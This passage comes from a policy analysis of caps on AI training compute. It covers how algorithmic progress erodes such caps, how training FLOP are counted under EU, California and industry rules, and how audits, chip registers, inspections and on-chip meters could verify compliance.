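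*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), however, suggests that better algorithms have helped small training runs less than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements from 2012 to 2023 on small models and could account for only a small part of the gain that earlier research had reported. Most of the rest came from the change to the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the size of the run. If later improvements also work best at large scale, developers under a low cap could not make full use of them, and the cap would lose its force more slowly than the threefold figure implies.

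For the leading companies, threefold now looks more like a low estimate than a central one. Nobody outside those companies has the data to tell whether the right figure is fivefold or tenfold. At those rates, the cap would have to fall below 10^22 in two to three years to stay equally strict.

### The sudden improvement in pretraining loss

Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses for 13 of its models on a sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

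Under a scaling law, steady growth in compute makes loss fall more and more slowly, so something else must have changed. OpenAI's methods may have suddenly become much more efficient, perhaps with the help of AI, or the company may have fallen behind and then caught up. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research in a model finished around March. If that is right, the steep line is a one-time correction and is weak evidence about the next few years.

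OpenAI has not published how much compute each model took, so neither explanation can be turned into an annual rate of algorithmic progress. Mowshowitz notes that the test sample is small, that the older models may have split text into tokens differently, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right but does not rule it out.

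Two broad indices of ability showed no such break in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers suggested on 5 December that this is because models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, as when reasoning through a problem, which loss does not measure. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, a model can get much better at predicting each token without improving equally in what it can do with thousands of them.

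So loss is also loosely connected to ability, though more closely than compute is. Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is still useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

### A six-week delay in pretraining

Anthropic also provides an example of a company holding back a large training run while continuing its research. In November it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

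The AI Futures Project used its model of AI development to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days, or roughly one day for every two or three weeks of waiting (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The project's model also implies that if Anthropic always waited 14 days before using a new AI model for AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

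The difference arises because research continues during a pretraining delay. Staff and AI agents keep running experiments, and the company can use what they learn to improve its methods for the postponed run. Someone who thinks large runs still drive progress would expect a longer delay.

Advocates of a cap could fairly object that six weeks is a poor test of their proposal, because Anthropic will still do the full run in January, whereas a cap would forbid it permanently. The estimate is better evidence about the research that would continue under a cap. If that research matters so much more than the date of one large run, a cap that doesn't restrict it will quickly lose its effect.

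### Lowering the cap

The most direct response is to lower the cap as methods improve, as Yudkowsky and others proposed. If methods improved threefold each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^19 after ten years, an amount of computation a single H100 can do in 12 hours. Long before then, the government would be regulating universities and small companies instead of a handful of large data centers.

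Someone also has to decide how fast to lower the cap. A law could set a schedule in advance, such as a threefold cut every year, which would keep the rule simple and leave officials nothing to decide. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, the cap would be 37 times too loose after three years. If it fell 1.8-fold a year, the cap would be almost five times too strict. To do better, officials would need to know which methods companies had found and how much compute they saved. Companies guard that information closely, and each would have an interest in how officials interpreted it. Officials would therefore depend on industry for facts, much as officials who write detailed rules do.

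Trigger thresholds can keep up more easily than a cap because they can be tied to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the fixed European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. In contrast, it forecasts that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would capture a fairly stable number, about 14 to 16 new models a year. A cap could not work this way, because the largest legal run would stop growing once the cap took effect, and a threshold tied to that run would stay fixed while training methods kept improving.

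### Restricting research or accepting a delay

MIRI would restrict research that makes training more efficient, which would require officials to judge individual projects. A cap on large runs would not stop much of this research by itself. Barnett (2025), a researcher at MIRI, points out that algorithmic progress may limit what governments can achieve by controlling compute. He examined 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute it took to develop each one. About half could have been developed even if no experiment had been allowed more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

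This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to cap training runs without limiting research. It may be less serious for a cap combined with a limit on companies' total research compute, though such a limit needs its own definitions and auditors. Barnett's list also covers only methods that people invented, and AI agents can run many more small experiments than human researchers can.

A government could instead leave the cap where it is and treat it as a way to gain time. Suppose that, with today's methods, someone would need D FLOP to train a dangerous model, and the cap is C. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the cap stops preventing that model after

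log(D / C) / log r years.

If D is 10^27 and C is 10^24, the cap gains about 6.3 years when r is 3 and three years when r is 10. A cap of 10^26 would gain about two years when r is 3 and one year when r is 10. Only the 6.3-year gain is longer than the five-year pause that Scher and colleagues think could reduce the risk substantially.

These times assume that the danger comes from one trained model and not from heavy use of inference, which would make it arrive sooner. They also leave out any slowing of research that the cap might cause, which would make it arrive later. The largest uncertainty is D. If it were 10^25 instead of 10^27, a cap of 10^24 would gain only about two years at the slower rate. So even a government that never changed the cap would need someone to watch the research and decide when the time was nearly up, before anyone trained a model that settled the question.

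## How the compute of a training run is counted

A cap needs a rule for adding up the calculations that thousands of chips perform over months. Two standard methods estimate that total for the main stage of training to within a few tens of percent. Developers and regulators have more trouble deciding which other calculations to count, and their decision can change the total up to tenfold.

### Counting from the model's design

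The first method is the rule of thumb of six FLOP for each parameter and each token. Many newer models need a correction. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer published unusually full figures, is a "mixture of experts". It contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each token. DeepSeek (2024) reports that the model has 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token, and that pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens. So

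6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, about 18 times as much and far above the European threshold of 10^25. The count that uses only active parameters is well below the threshold. It is the correct count because a parameter that is inactive for a token takes no part in the calculation for that token.

Official documents could be clearer about which parameters to count. The formula in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), an April draft, used active parameters. The final text, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), refers to the total number of parameters but offers the formula only for some "dense" models, in which every parameter is active. The developer of a mixture of experts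 has to use a more general method, multiplying the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. A hurried reader could easily put the total of 671 billion parameters into the simpler formula by mistake.

The method also depends on what counts as one operation. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in a single step, and Epoch AI counts that step as two FLOP to match how manufacturers report chip speeds. A law that counted it as one would halve DeepSeek-V3's total. The formula also leaves out some work that depends on how much text the model reads at once, though this is usually a small share of the total for a large model. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas and puts DeepSeek-V3 at 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about 12% below the total from this method.

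### Counting from the chips

The second method starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak achieved.

DeepSeek pretrained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a little under eight weeks, or 2.664 million chip-hours (9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds). An H800 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so at full speed the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Chips never run at full speed for long, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 35% of peak speed, they would have performed 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as the first method gives.

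This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 35% comes from dividing the first result by 9.5 × 10^24. The figure is at least plausible, since Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that companies achieve between 15% and 35% when they pretrain models on H800s. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and that range would have estimated between 1.4 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the run.

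Using the wrong peak speed can also distort the estimate. DeepSeek did most of the calculations with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. Combining the 8-bit peak with a 35% share would give 6.6 × 10^24 operations, about twice the right answer. The method works well only when the estimator has measured how busy the chips were and knows which peak the percentage refers to. This is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations from a model's design when it has enough information.

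The methods also differ when chips repeat work. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole prediction step would raise the compute from six FLOP per parameter per token to about eight, and a hardware estimate would include the extra two unless they were subtracted. The Commission leaves out these repeated calculations, as does the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of counting principles from an association of leading AI companies. Both exclude them on the grounds that the repetition saves memory without making the model more capable.

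The European Commission lets developers use either method if they believe the true amount is within 30% of the total they report. The April draft had accepted only approximations that changed the total by less than 5%, which is also the Forum's tolerance. The Commission still wants the total to two significant figures, although the second digit is nearly meaningless with a 30% margin of error.

A 30% margin of error is reasonable for a trigger threshold. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.17 × 10^25 and avoided some duties, but the Commission can still designate its model. Under a cap of 10^25, the government would have to accept such overruns or make developers plan for no more than about 7.7 × 10^24, so that a 30% error would not put them over the limit.

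### What else belongs in the total

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written to advise the Commission, found no standard way to measure training compute across model designs and training methods. It recommends counting all compute that directly contributes to changing a released model's parameters, with a few specific exclusions. The table compares how California, the Commission and the industry's association treat the main disputed items.

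| Item | California Legislature (SB 53) | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed and exploratory runs | Not mentioned | Excluded if only people's lessons carry over | Discarded versions excluded |
| Synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counted unless the data are public | Not mentioned |
| Training of a larger "teacher" model | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not mentioned |
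| Reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted, except the training of separate grading models | Not mentioned |
| Fine-tuning someone else's model | Added to the original run | New duties above one third of the original compute | Not mentioned |
| Merged models | Not mentioned by name | All the merged models counted | Counted together if trained further after merging |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Integer and floating-point operations counted, with no weighting | All operations count equally | All operations count equally |

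To see how much these choices matter, suppose a company pretrains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. This takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold or a cap set at the same level.

### Experiments, synthetic data and teachers

Before the final run, developers test ideas on smaller models, abandon some versions and start again. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. If our example company had a similar share and counted all of its research, its total would be between 4 × 10^25 and 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Because these are shares of spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, the actual total would be lower, but still far over the limit.

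A good reason to leave experiments out of the count is that one experiment may help with five later models, and nobody could say how much of its compute belongs to each. But the European Commission excludes experiments only where they help "through lessons learnt by humans". AI agents now run many experiments, read the results and choose what to try next. It is unclear whether an experiment counts when an agent learned the lesson.

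A similar problem arises when training goes wrong and the developer returns to an earlier saved copy, losing the work done since. DeepSeek reported that it never had to do this. If our company lost compute equal to 15% of what its successful training used, its chips would have performed 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. The Forum's exclusion of discarded versions probably covers the lost compute, but the Commission's list does not mention it.

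Synthetic data are text or other material that a model produces for training. Generating them for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its pretraining, according to Epoch AI, which calls this an extreme case. The same proportion would bring our company's total to 1.13 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission also counts samples that the developer discards, so a company that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten must count all 100.

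However, the Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data apart from other public text. A company near the limit could therefore lower its official total by publishing its synthetic data. Under a trigger threshold, the prospect of giving the data to competitors may be enough to deter it. Under a cap, where the alternative would be an illegal model, it would probably publish. Some synthetic data generation is also hard to classify. For example, the developers of Kimi K2 had models create whole practice environments, including tools, tasks and grading rules.

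In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model, and the student's total can be counted with or without the compute used to train the teacher. Meta, for example, used a larger model called Behemoth to help train the smaller Llama 4 models. If our company's model had learned from a teacher trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, its total would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP without the teacher's training and 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP with it. The Commission leaves out the teacher's training, but its rule on private synthetic data suggests that the compute spent generating the teacher's text for the student would count.

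Including teachers has a problem too, because it can count the same compute more than once. The compute used to train a teacher with ten students would appear in ten totals. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the company's R1 series, and the R1 that DeepSeek later released was built on V3's pretrained version. If the teacher was built the same way, adding its whole total to V3's would count the same pretraining twice. Under a cap, leaving teachers out would matter less over time, because new teachers would also have to stay within the limit.

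### Reinforcement learning

Pretraining uses existing text, but in reinforcement learning the model first has to generate the tokens it trains on, which takes about two FLOP per parameter per token. Suppose our company's model generates 10 trillion tokens of attempted solutions, and the company trains it on the best tenth. Generating the attempts takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and training on the selected ones takes 6 × 10^23. Including pretraining, the total is 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP if only training counts and 1.16 × 10^25 if generation counts too.

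California's SB 53 counts compute used for reinforcement learning but doesn't separate these two parts. The Commission generally says developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, which probably includes the failed attempts. But it excludes compute used to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score the attempts. Epoch AI points out that reward models can take a lot of compute and their quality strongly affects what the main model learns. A developer could therefore report a lower total by shifting some compute from the main model to the reward model.

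Hardware estimates are also less reliable for reinforcement learning. Chips use less of their capacity when they generate text, so Denain and Wu assume that they achieve only 5% to 20% of peak speed there. An auditor who applied a pretraining figure of 30% to a stage that achieved 10% would triple the count for that stage.

### Models that start from other models

Suppose one company releases an open model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a second company trains it for another 4 × 10^25. SB 53 adds the two amounts, so the resulting model, at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, is a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use. On one reading, neither company would qualify, so nobody would have to publish anything about the model.

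The European Commission treats everything the original developer later does to a model as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Its duties to document the training then cover only the modification. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes one third as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach.

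The largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25, so a company that used 5 × 10^24 to modify the model would take on no new duties. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original total, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is only 3.3 × 10^24 for a model that poses systemic risk. The same modification would then bring the full set of duties because the original developer had kept its total secret.

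The rule also lets some models pass 10^25 FLOP unnoticed. If a company adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the addition is less than a third of the original. The AI Office had proposed adding the two amounts if the modifier could reasonably know the original model's compute. The Commission's final section on modifiers has no such rule. Three companies could each add 30% of the running total in turn, which would more than double the model's compute without any company crossing the one-third threshold.

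A cap could not work if it counted only the compute each company used itself, because ten companies, or ten subsidiaries of one company, could each train the same model up to the limit and pass it on. The total would have to include the compute used by every owner of the model, and each new owner would need a reliable record of how much the earlier ones had used.

Merging raises a similar question. Developers sometimes average the parameters of several versions of a model, which can combine their strengths with very little computation. Suppose a company merges three versions with totals of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each, which add up to 1.2 × 10^25. If all three grew from the same pretraining run of 3.5 × 10^24, the chips performed only 5 × 10^24 FLOP altogether. The Commission requires developers to include the compute used to produce all the merged parameters, but does not explain how to count a shared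 pretraining run.

### Low-precision arithmetic

Chips calculate faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers, but less precisely. If a law counted an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, DeepSeek-V3's total would fall from 3.3 × 10^24 to a little over half that. The Commission and the Forum count the two equally, and the available evidence supports that choice. DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens, both with 8-bit and with 16-bit numbers, and found that the loss differed by less than 0.25%, so the 8-bit operations were nearly as useful for training.

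Developers now choose low precision because it saves time and money. If a cap counted all operations equally, whatever their precision, a company that had plenty of chips but had reached its legal limit of FLOP would have a reason to go back to slower, more exact arithmetic, which might improve the model slightly without adding to the company's total.

### How much detail a cap would need, and who would write it

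The Commission's counting rules fit into an annex of a few pages, much closer in length to the first Basel Accord than to its later versions. Even so, the annex contains two definitions of training compute. The narrower one covers only calculations that directly change the parameters. It helps determine whether a model is general-purpose, with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The broader one helps determine whether a model poses systemic risk.

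A law capping training runs would need more than the annex provides. For example, it would have to say when the count ends, because companies keep training their models after release. The Commission tells developers whose estimates fall below 10^25 to keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life. Under a cap that counted this way, if our company released its model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and improved it a little each month, it would eventually have to stop. It might then need permission even for training that fixed a safety problem. The choice of what to exclude also affects safety. The Commission leaves out compute spent only on testing a model, and a cap that included it would give a company near the limit a reason to test less.

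Governments would also have to choose the limit and the counting rule together. Most published compute totals for past models, including those cited earlier in the debate over a cap, cover the training of the released model and leave out the compute used for experiments and for generating synthetic data. A government that based its limit on those totals but then counted all the compute could make the cap several times stricter than it intended.

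Lawmakers can leave much of the counting method open when they set a trigger threshold. The California Legislature addressed it in a few lines of SB 53, so whether the law covers a model pretrained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP may depend on how the developer treats synthetic data. The yearly review of the law's definitions must, however, consider input from industry, academics and others. Under a cap, a developer that could choose its own counting method, as SB 27 would allow, could pick whichever one made its next run legal.

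Companies have much of the knowledge needed to write rules for counting compute, and the Forum's principles show what they might write on their own. Most of the Forum's exclusions lower the compute total. Several make technical sense, but the Forum also proposes that a developer report only the best variant of a model every six months, which would be of little use under a cap that applied to every variant.

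The Commission wrote its guidelines after a month of public consultation and with advice from outside experts. Between the draft and the final version, it widened the margin of error and raised the threshold for a general-purpose model from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. It explained the higher threshold by noting that some of the smaller models it had used as examples came from noncommercial research groups. Both changes make compliance easier for developers, but that does not show that they resulted from company lobbying.

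Outside experts also depend partly on industry. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that much of their guidance is based on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies. They also expect every definition to encourage designs that satisfy its wording but evade its purpose, and they think their advice would probably have been different a year earlier. A cap would therefore need industry's help, as detailed rules do, but on a much narrower set of questions. Independent researchers could check many of the answers by repeating the arithmetic.

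The counting rules would also need frequent revision. The Commission can change its guidelines without a new law, but under a treaty the United States and China would both have to accept each change, and each would know which of its own companies would gain or lose from it.

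## Can a limit on training runs be verified and enforced?

Regulators in the European Union, the United States and Britain depend on developers to tell them how much compute they used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary system, and found that none had an independent technical way to check that a reported total was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, but these are the company's own records.

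Self-reporting may be good enough for a trigger threshold, because a company that understates its training compute only avoids some duties. Under a cap, a company that did the same could build a model that nobody may legally build. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that auditors have to confirm both that the chips they know about are doing what the company says and that the company isn't using other chips out of their sight. Most methods help with only one of these tasks.

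### Developers' reports and outside audits

A developer's own report of its total training compute is the cheapest check and the only one in wide use. A developer that reports a false total commits an offense, and employees who know the true figure have a specific claim to contradict. But the report alone can't verify the total if the company is willing to lie.

Larsen and Dean would have companies publish their compute figures about every two weeks, at first as part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. They would later move the figures into financial disclosures, where misreporting carries real liability. They expect directors would then check the numbers to protect themselves, but acknowledge that executives might still lie or staff might cheat without their leaders' knowledge.

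An outside auditor can check a reported total against other evidence. For a single run, the auditor could calculate the FLOP from the model's design and again from the chip-hours, then see whether the electricity bills fit. To find runs that the company left out, the auditor needs a log of every job on every chip. Larsen and Dean's log would record who owned each research job, which chips it used and for how long, its code and data, and any other jobs it started. The logged hours and the idle hours should add up to the hours the company's chips were available. Companies could build such a log with ordinary software, but no law requires one yet. SB 27 would delay independent checks until 18 months after its cap took effect.

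Larsen and Dean do not think the basic version of their system could withstand the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep errors to about 6% even under that pressure. The estimate assumes the full system of logs, disclosures and outside verification, plus extra measures against cheating. Nobody has tested the system on a company trying to deceive the auditor.

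The 6% also refers to how a company divides its compute among uses, not to the size of one training run. An error of that size might be tolerable for a limit on the share used for research. But a company with a million H100 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, and 6% of that is more than 7 × 10^26, enough for seven runs of 10^26 FLOP or more than 700 at MIRI's limit of 10^24. Hiding a large run may be harder than this comparison suggests, because the run ties up thousands of chips for weeks. A mislabeled job would still appear in the log, and an auditor could examine the largest jobs individually.

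Auditors could also check a declared run by repeating parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model's parameters at regular intervals and record the data used in between. The auditor would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training and see whether the results closely matched the next saved copy. If the developer had falsified a fraction f of the intervals, an auditor who repeated k of them would catch at least one with a probability of about

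1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 5% of the intervals were false, repeating 60 of them would catch the developer about 95% of the time. In a run with 10,000 intervals, that would take 0.6% of the original compute. Ansari says the method still needs research, because nobody has developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure. The method also can't reveal hidden runs, because it only checks those the developer declared.

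### Cloud providers' records

To bill customers and detect fraud, companies that rent out computing power already record which chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves between the chips. Regulators could use these records today to estimate the size of a customer's training run without relying on the customer. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, also called for American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models.

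These records are less independent when the cloud provider and the AI developer are the same company, as at Google. They also don't cover developers that own their data centers. Each provider has records only of the work done on its own chips, so a regulator would have to combine records from all of them.

Providers can often tell AI training from other work without reading the customer's code, because training has a distinctive pattern of power use and network traffic. In one test that Ansari cites, software identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs in a month, 100 of them AI training, and the software is wrong 5% of the time about both kinds. It would correctly flag 95 training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others. The provider would need a second check, such as a minimum number of chip-hours, before reporting anyone. Researchers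 have not systematically tested the software on jobs that customers try to disguise.

### Registers of chips

A chip register would give each AI chip an identity number and track it from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors would then know how many chips a company should have, and where. No international register exists, but Ansari thinks governments could set one up fairly soon because so few companies make the necessary parts. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces almost all of the most advanced AI processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features.

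MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, relies heavily on such a register. Within 120 days, every country would have to declare all clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. The declaration would give each cluster's location, the number and type of chips, their serial numbers and how they connect. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials had certified its destruction. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared data center.

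The treaty would also require countries to bring scattered chips together. Large data centers could stay where they are, with monitoring equipment installed. Owners of smaller clusters would have to move their chips into monitored facilities, but they would still own the chips and could use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Governments could buy chips from people who would rather sell, or offer cheap electricity in return for cooperation. Having fewer sites would make it easier to inspect the chips, and for other countries to disable them if a government broke the treaty.

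Scher and colleagues' timetable suggests that 120 days is too short. They expect clusters above 10,000 H100s to be under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest, down to 16 chips, could take two years. At the speed they assume, a cluster of each size could first complete a run of 10^24 FLOP at about the time monitoring reaches it, so a cheat who started on the first day would have little time to spare.

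Officials could also check a registered chip's location by having a trusted server send it a coded challenge and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometers from the server. According to Ansari, researchers who studied this method thought it feasible on chips in the near future and estimated that setting it up and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. It would help officials notice when someone had moved a chip abroad, but it wouldn't show what the chip was calculating.

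### Inspecting data centers

Inspectors inside a data center can count the chips, see how they are connected and compare both with the register. This requires legal access and trained staff, but little new technology. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites. No government inspects data centers in this way to check training compute.

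Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Under MIRI's treaty, operators would declare their work, and inspectors could rerun some of it and measure power, heat and network traffic. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than inference did, so inspectors could fit slow cables that let a data center serve customers but not train a large model. Ansari warns that this method is becoming less reliable as developers learn to train with less communication between chips. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because the model spends much of the training time generating text, as it does for customers.

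An experiment from November 2026 suggests that inspectors could detect undeclared training from a chip's electricity use alone. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used an external sensor to record 23.4 hours of the current a chip drew while idle, training models and running them (inference). A detection program developed using only the idle and inference recordings flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within seconds.

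The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is too few to establish a rate. If the same rate held in a data center with 100,000 chips, each with its own monitor, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, though they could ignore any that did not occur on many chips at once. The more serious weakness is that the program has to learn from a recording of honest work. Kimpson found that it could miss later training if the operator had corrupted that recording, so inspectors would have to supervise it. The program also detects training without measuring its size, so it would be most useful at sites where the operator had promised to do no training at all.

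If inspectors could not establish what a site's chips were doing, MIRI's treaty would require the owner to switch them off. That could happen often at first. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, concludes in his overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical verification tools are not ready. He expects that if governments agreed to pause training now, they would have to switch data centers off and use inspectors and satellites to check that they were off. Better tools would let the data centers reopen, so countries would give up less by joining a treaty.

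The treaty allows up to 20 "challenge inspections" of suspected secret sites in each country every year. The country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. But the treaty's executive council has to approve each inspection unanimously. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The draft treaty would need a similar rule to deal with the two countries MIRI worries about most.

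### Devices on the chips

A meter built into each chip could count its operations, and a lock could stop the chip after a set number. The H100 already has counters for this kind of information, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and someone who controls the chip's software might be able to alter them. One proposed design would spread 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Each circuit would disable part of the chip unless it regularly received coded permission from a regulator.

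No working prototype of such a meter exists. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have it. If work began now, the meters would be in wide use between about 2032 and 2034. But MIRI thinks existing chips could be retrofitted in one or two years once governments were tracking them.

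Metering one chip reveals little about whether a training run exceeds a cap, because a single H100 would need about 80 years to perform 10^24 FLOP. A regulator would have to know which chips were used to train the same model and add up their counts. Chips with secure areas can already produce signed records of what they ran, but Ansari notes that the current versions do not support jobs spread across many chips.

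A determined government could also tamper with chips in its possession. Ansari argues that the devices only need to make cheating cost a company more than complying, and to leave evidence if a government interferes with them. Altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for a major power, but someone who inserted a flaw during design or manufacturing could compromise a whole production run.

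### Why a higher cap is easier to police

Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. The table below shows how much computation clusters of different sizes would perform at 40% of that speed. The power figures cover only the chips, at 700 watts each. The last column draws on Scher and colleagues and on MIRI.

| H100 chips | Power | FLOP in 29 days | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How easy it is to find |
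|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 10^26 | 7 hours | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 10^25 | 2.9 days | Intelligence agencies can probably find it |
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 10^24 | 29 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 10^23 | 9.5 months | Difficult |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 1.6 × 10^22 | 5 years | Probably not reliably |

Breaking a cap of 10^26 FLOP within a month would take more than 100,000 of these chips. A site of that size needs large power lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Doing it over ten months would still take about 10,000 chips, which intelligence agencies could probably locate. Breaking a cap of 10^24 would take only 1,000 chips for a month or 100 for ten months, and a cluster of 100 draws too little power to stand out. Newer chips would use less electricity for the same run.

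A low cap also makes declared data centers harder to supervise. At a site with 100,000 chips, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy the whole site for a month, but a run of 10^24 would need only 1% of the chips for the same time. To enforce the lower limit, inspectors would need to know what every part of the site was doing. They would also need to be on site already, because all the chips together could finish the smaller run in seven hours, and the treaty allows a country 24 hours to admit a challenge inspection.

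MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days, not five years, to reach 10^24 FLOP. It assumes that the chips use 8-bit numbers and achieve half their peak speed in that format, which equals their full peak speed with 16-bit numbers. Most developers would be much slower in practice, but the assumption is reasonable for a plan that must allow for the most capable cheat. MIRI admits that nobody could reliably monitor clusters this small. Its plan relies instead on the run taking so long that someone would probably notice, and on 16 chips being too few to do much harm with the methods available.

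### Many sites, undeclared chips and runs abroad

The arithmetic above assumes that the chips are in one place. Developers have good reasons to train a model across several data centers, such as a shortage of electricity at any one of them. Chips must constantly exchange parameter updates during training, and long distances slow this down, but new methods need fewer exchanges. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, according to Ansari. One of these models, INTELLECT-1, was trained on about a trillion tokens, which would have taken about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is far below the frontier but above the level at which MIRI's treaty would require approval.

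Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written before California passed SB 53, warned that decentralized training could make a run's full size hard for governments to see. It was particularly skeptical of rules that require data center operators to check customers only above a certain amount of compute, since each operator sees only its own part of the work. It also conceded that training across thousands of separate sites might never work well.

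A cap would therefore have to apply to all the compute that goes into a model, wherever it is used, and inspectors would need to match records from different sites. MIRI's definition of a cluster includes chips in different places if they are networked to work together. Matching records should be manageable for a leading company with five enormous data centers, because inspectors would know about all of them. It would be much harder with many small owners, whom inspectors would also need to monitor if the cap were low.

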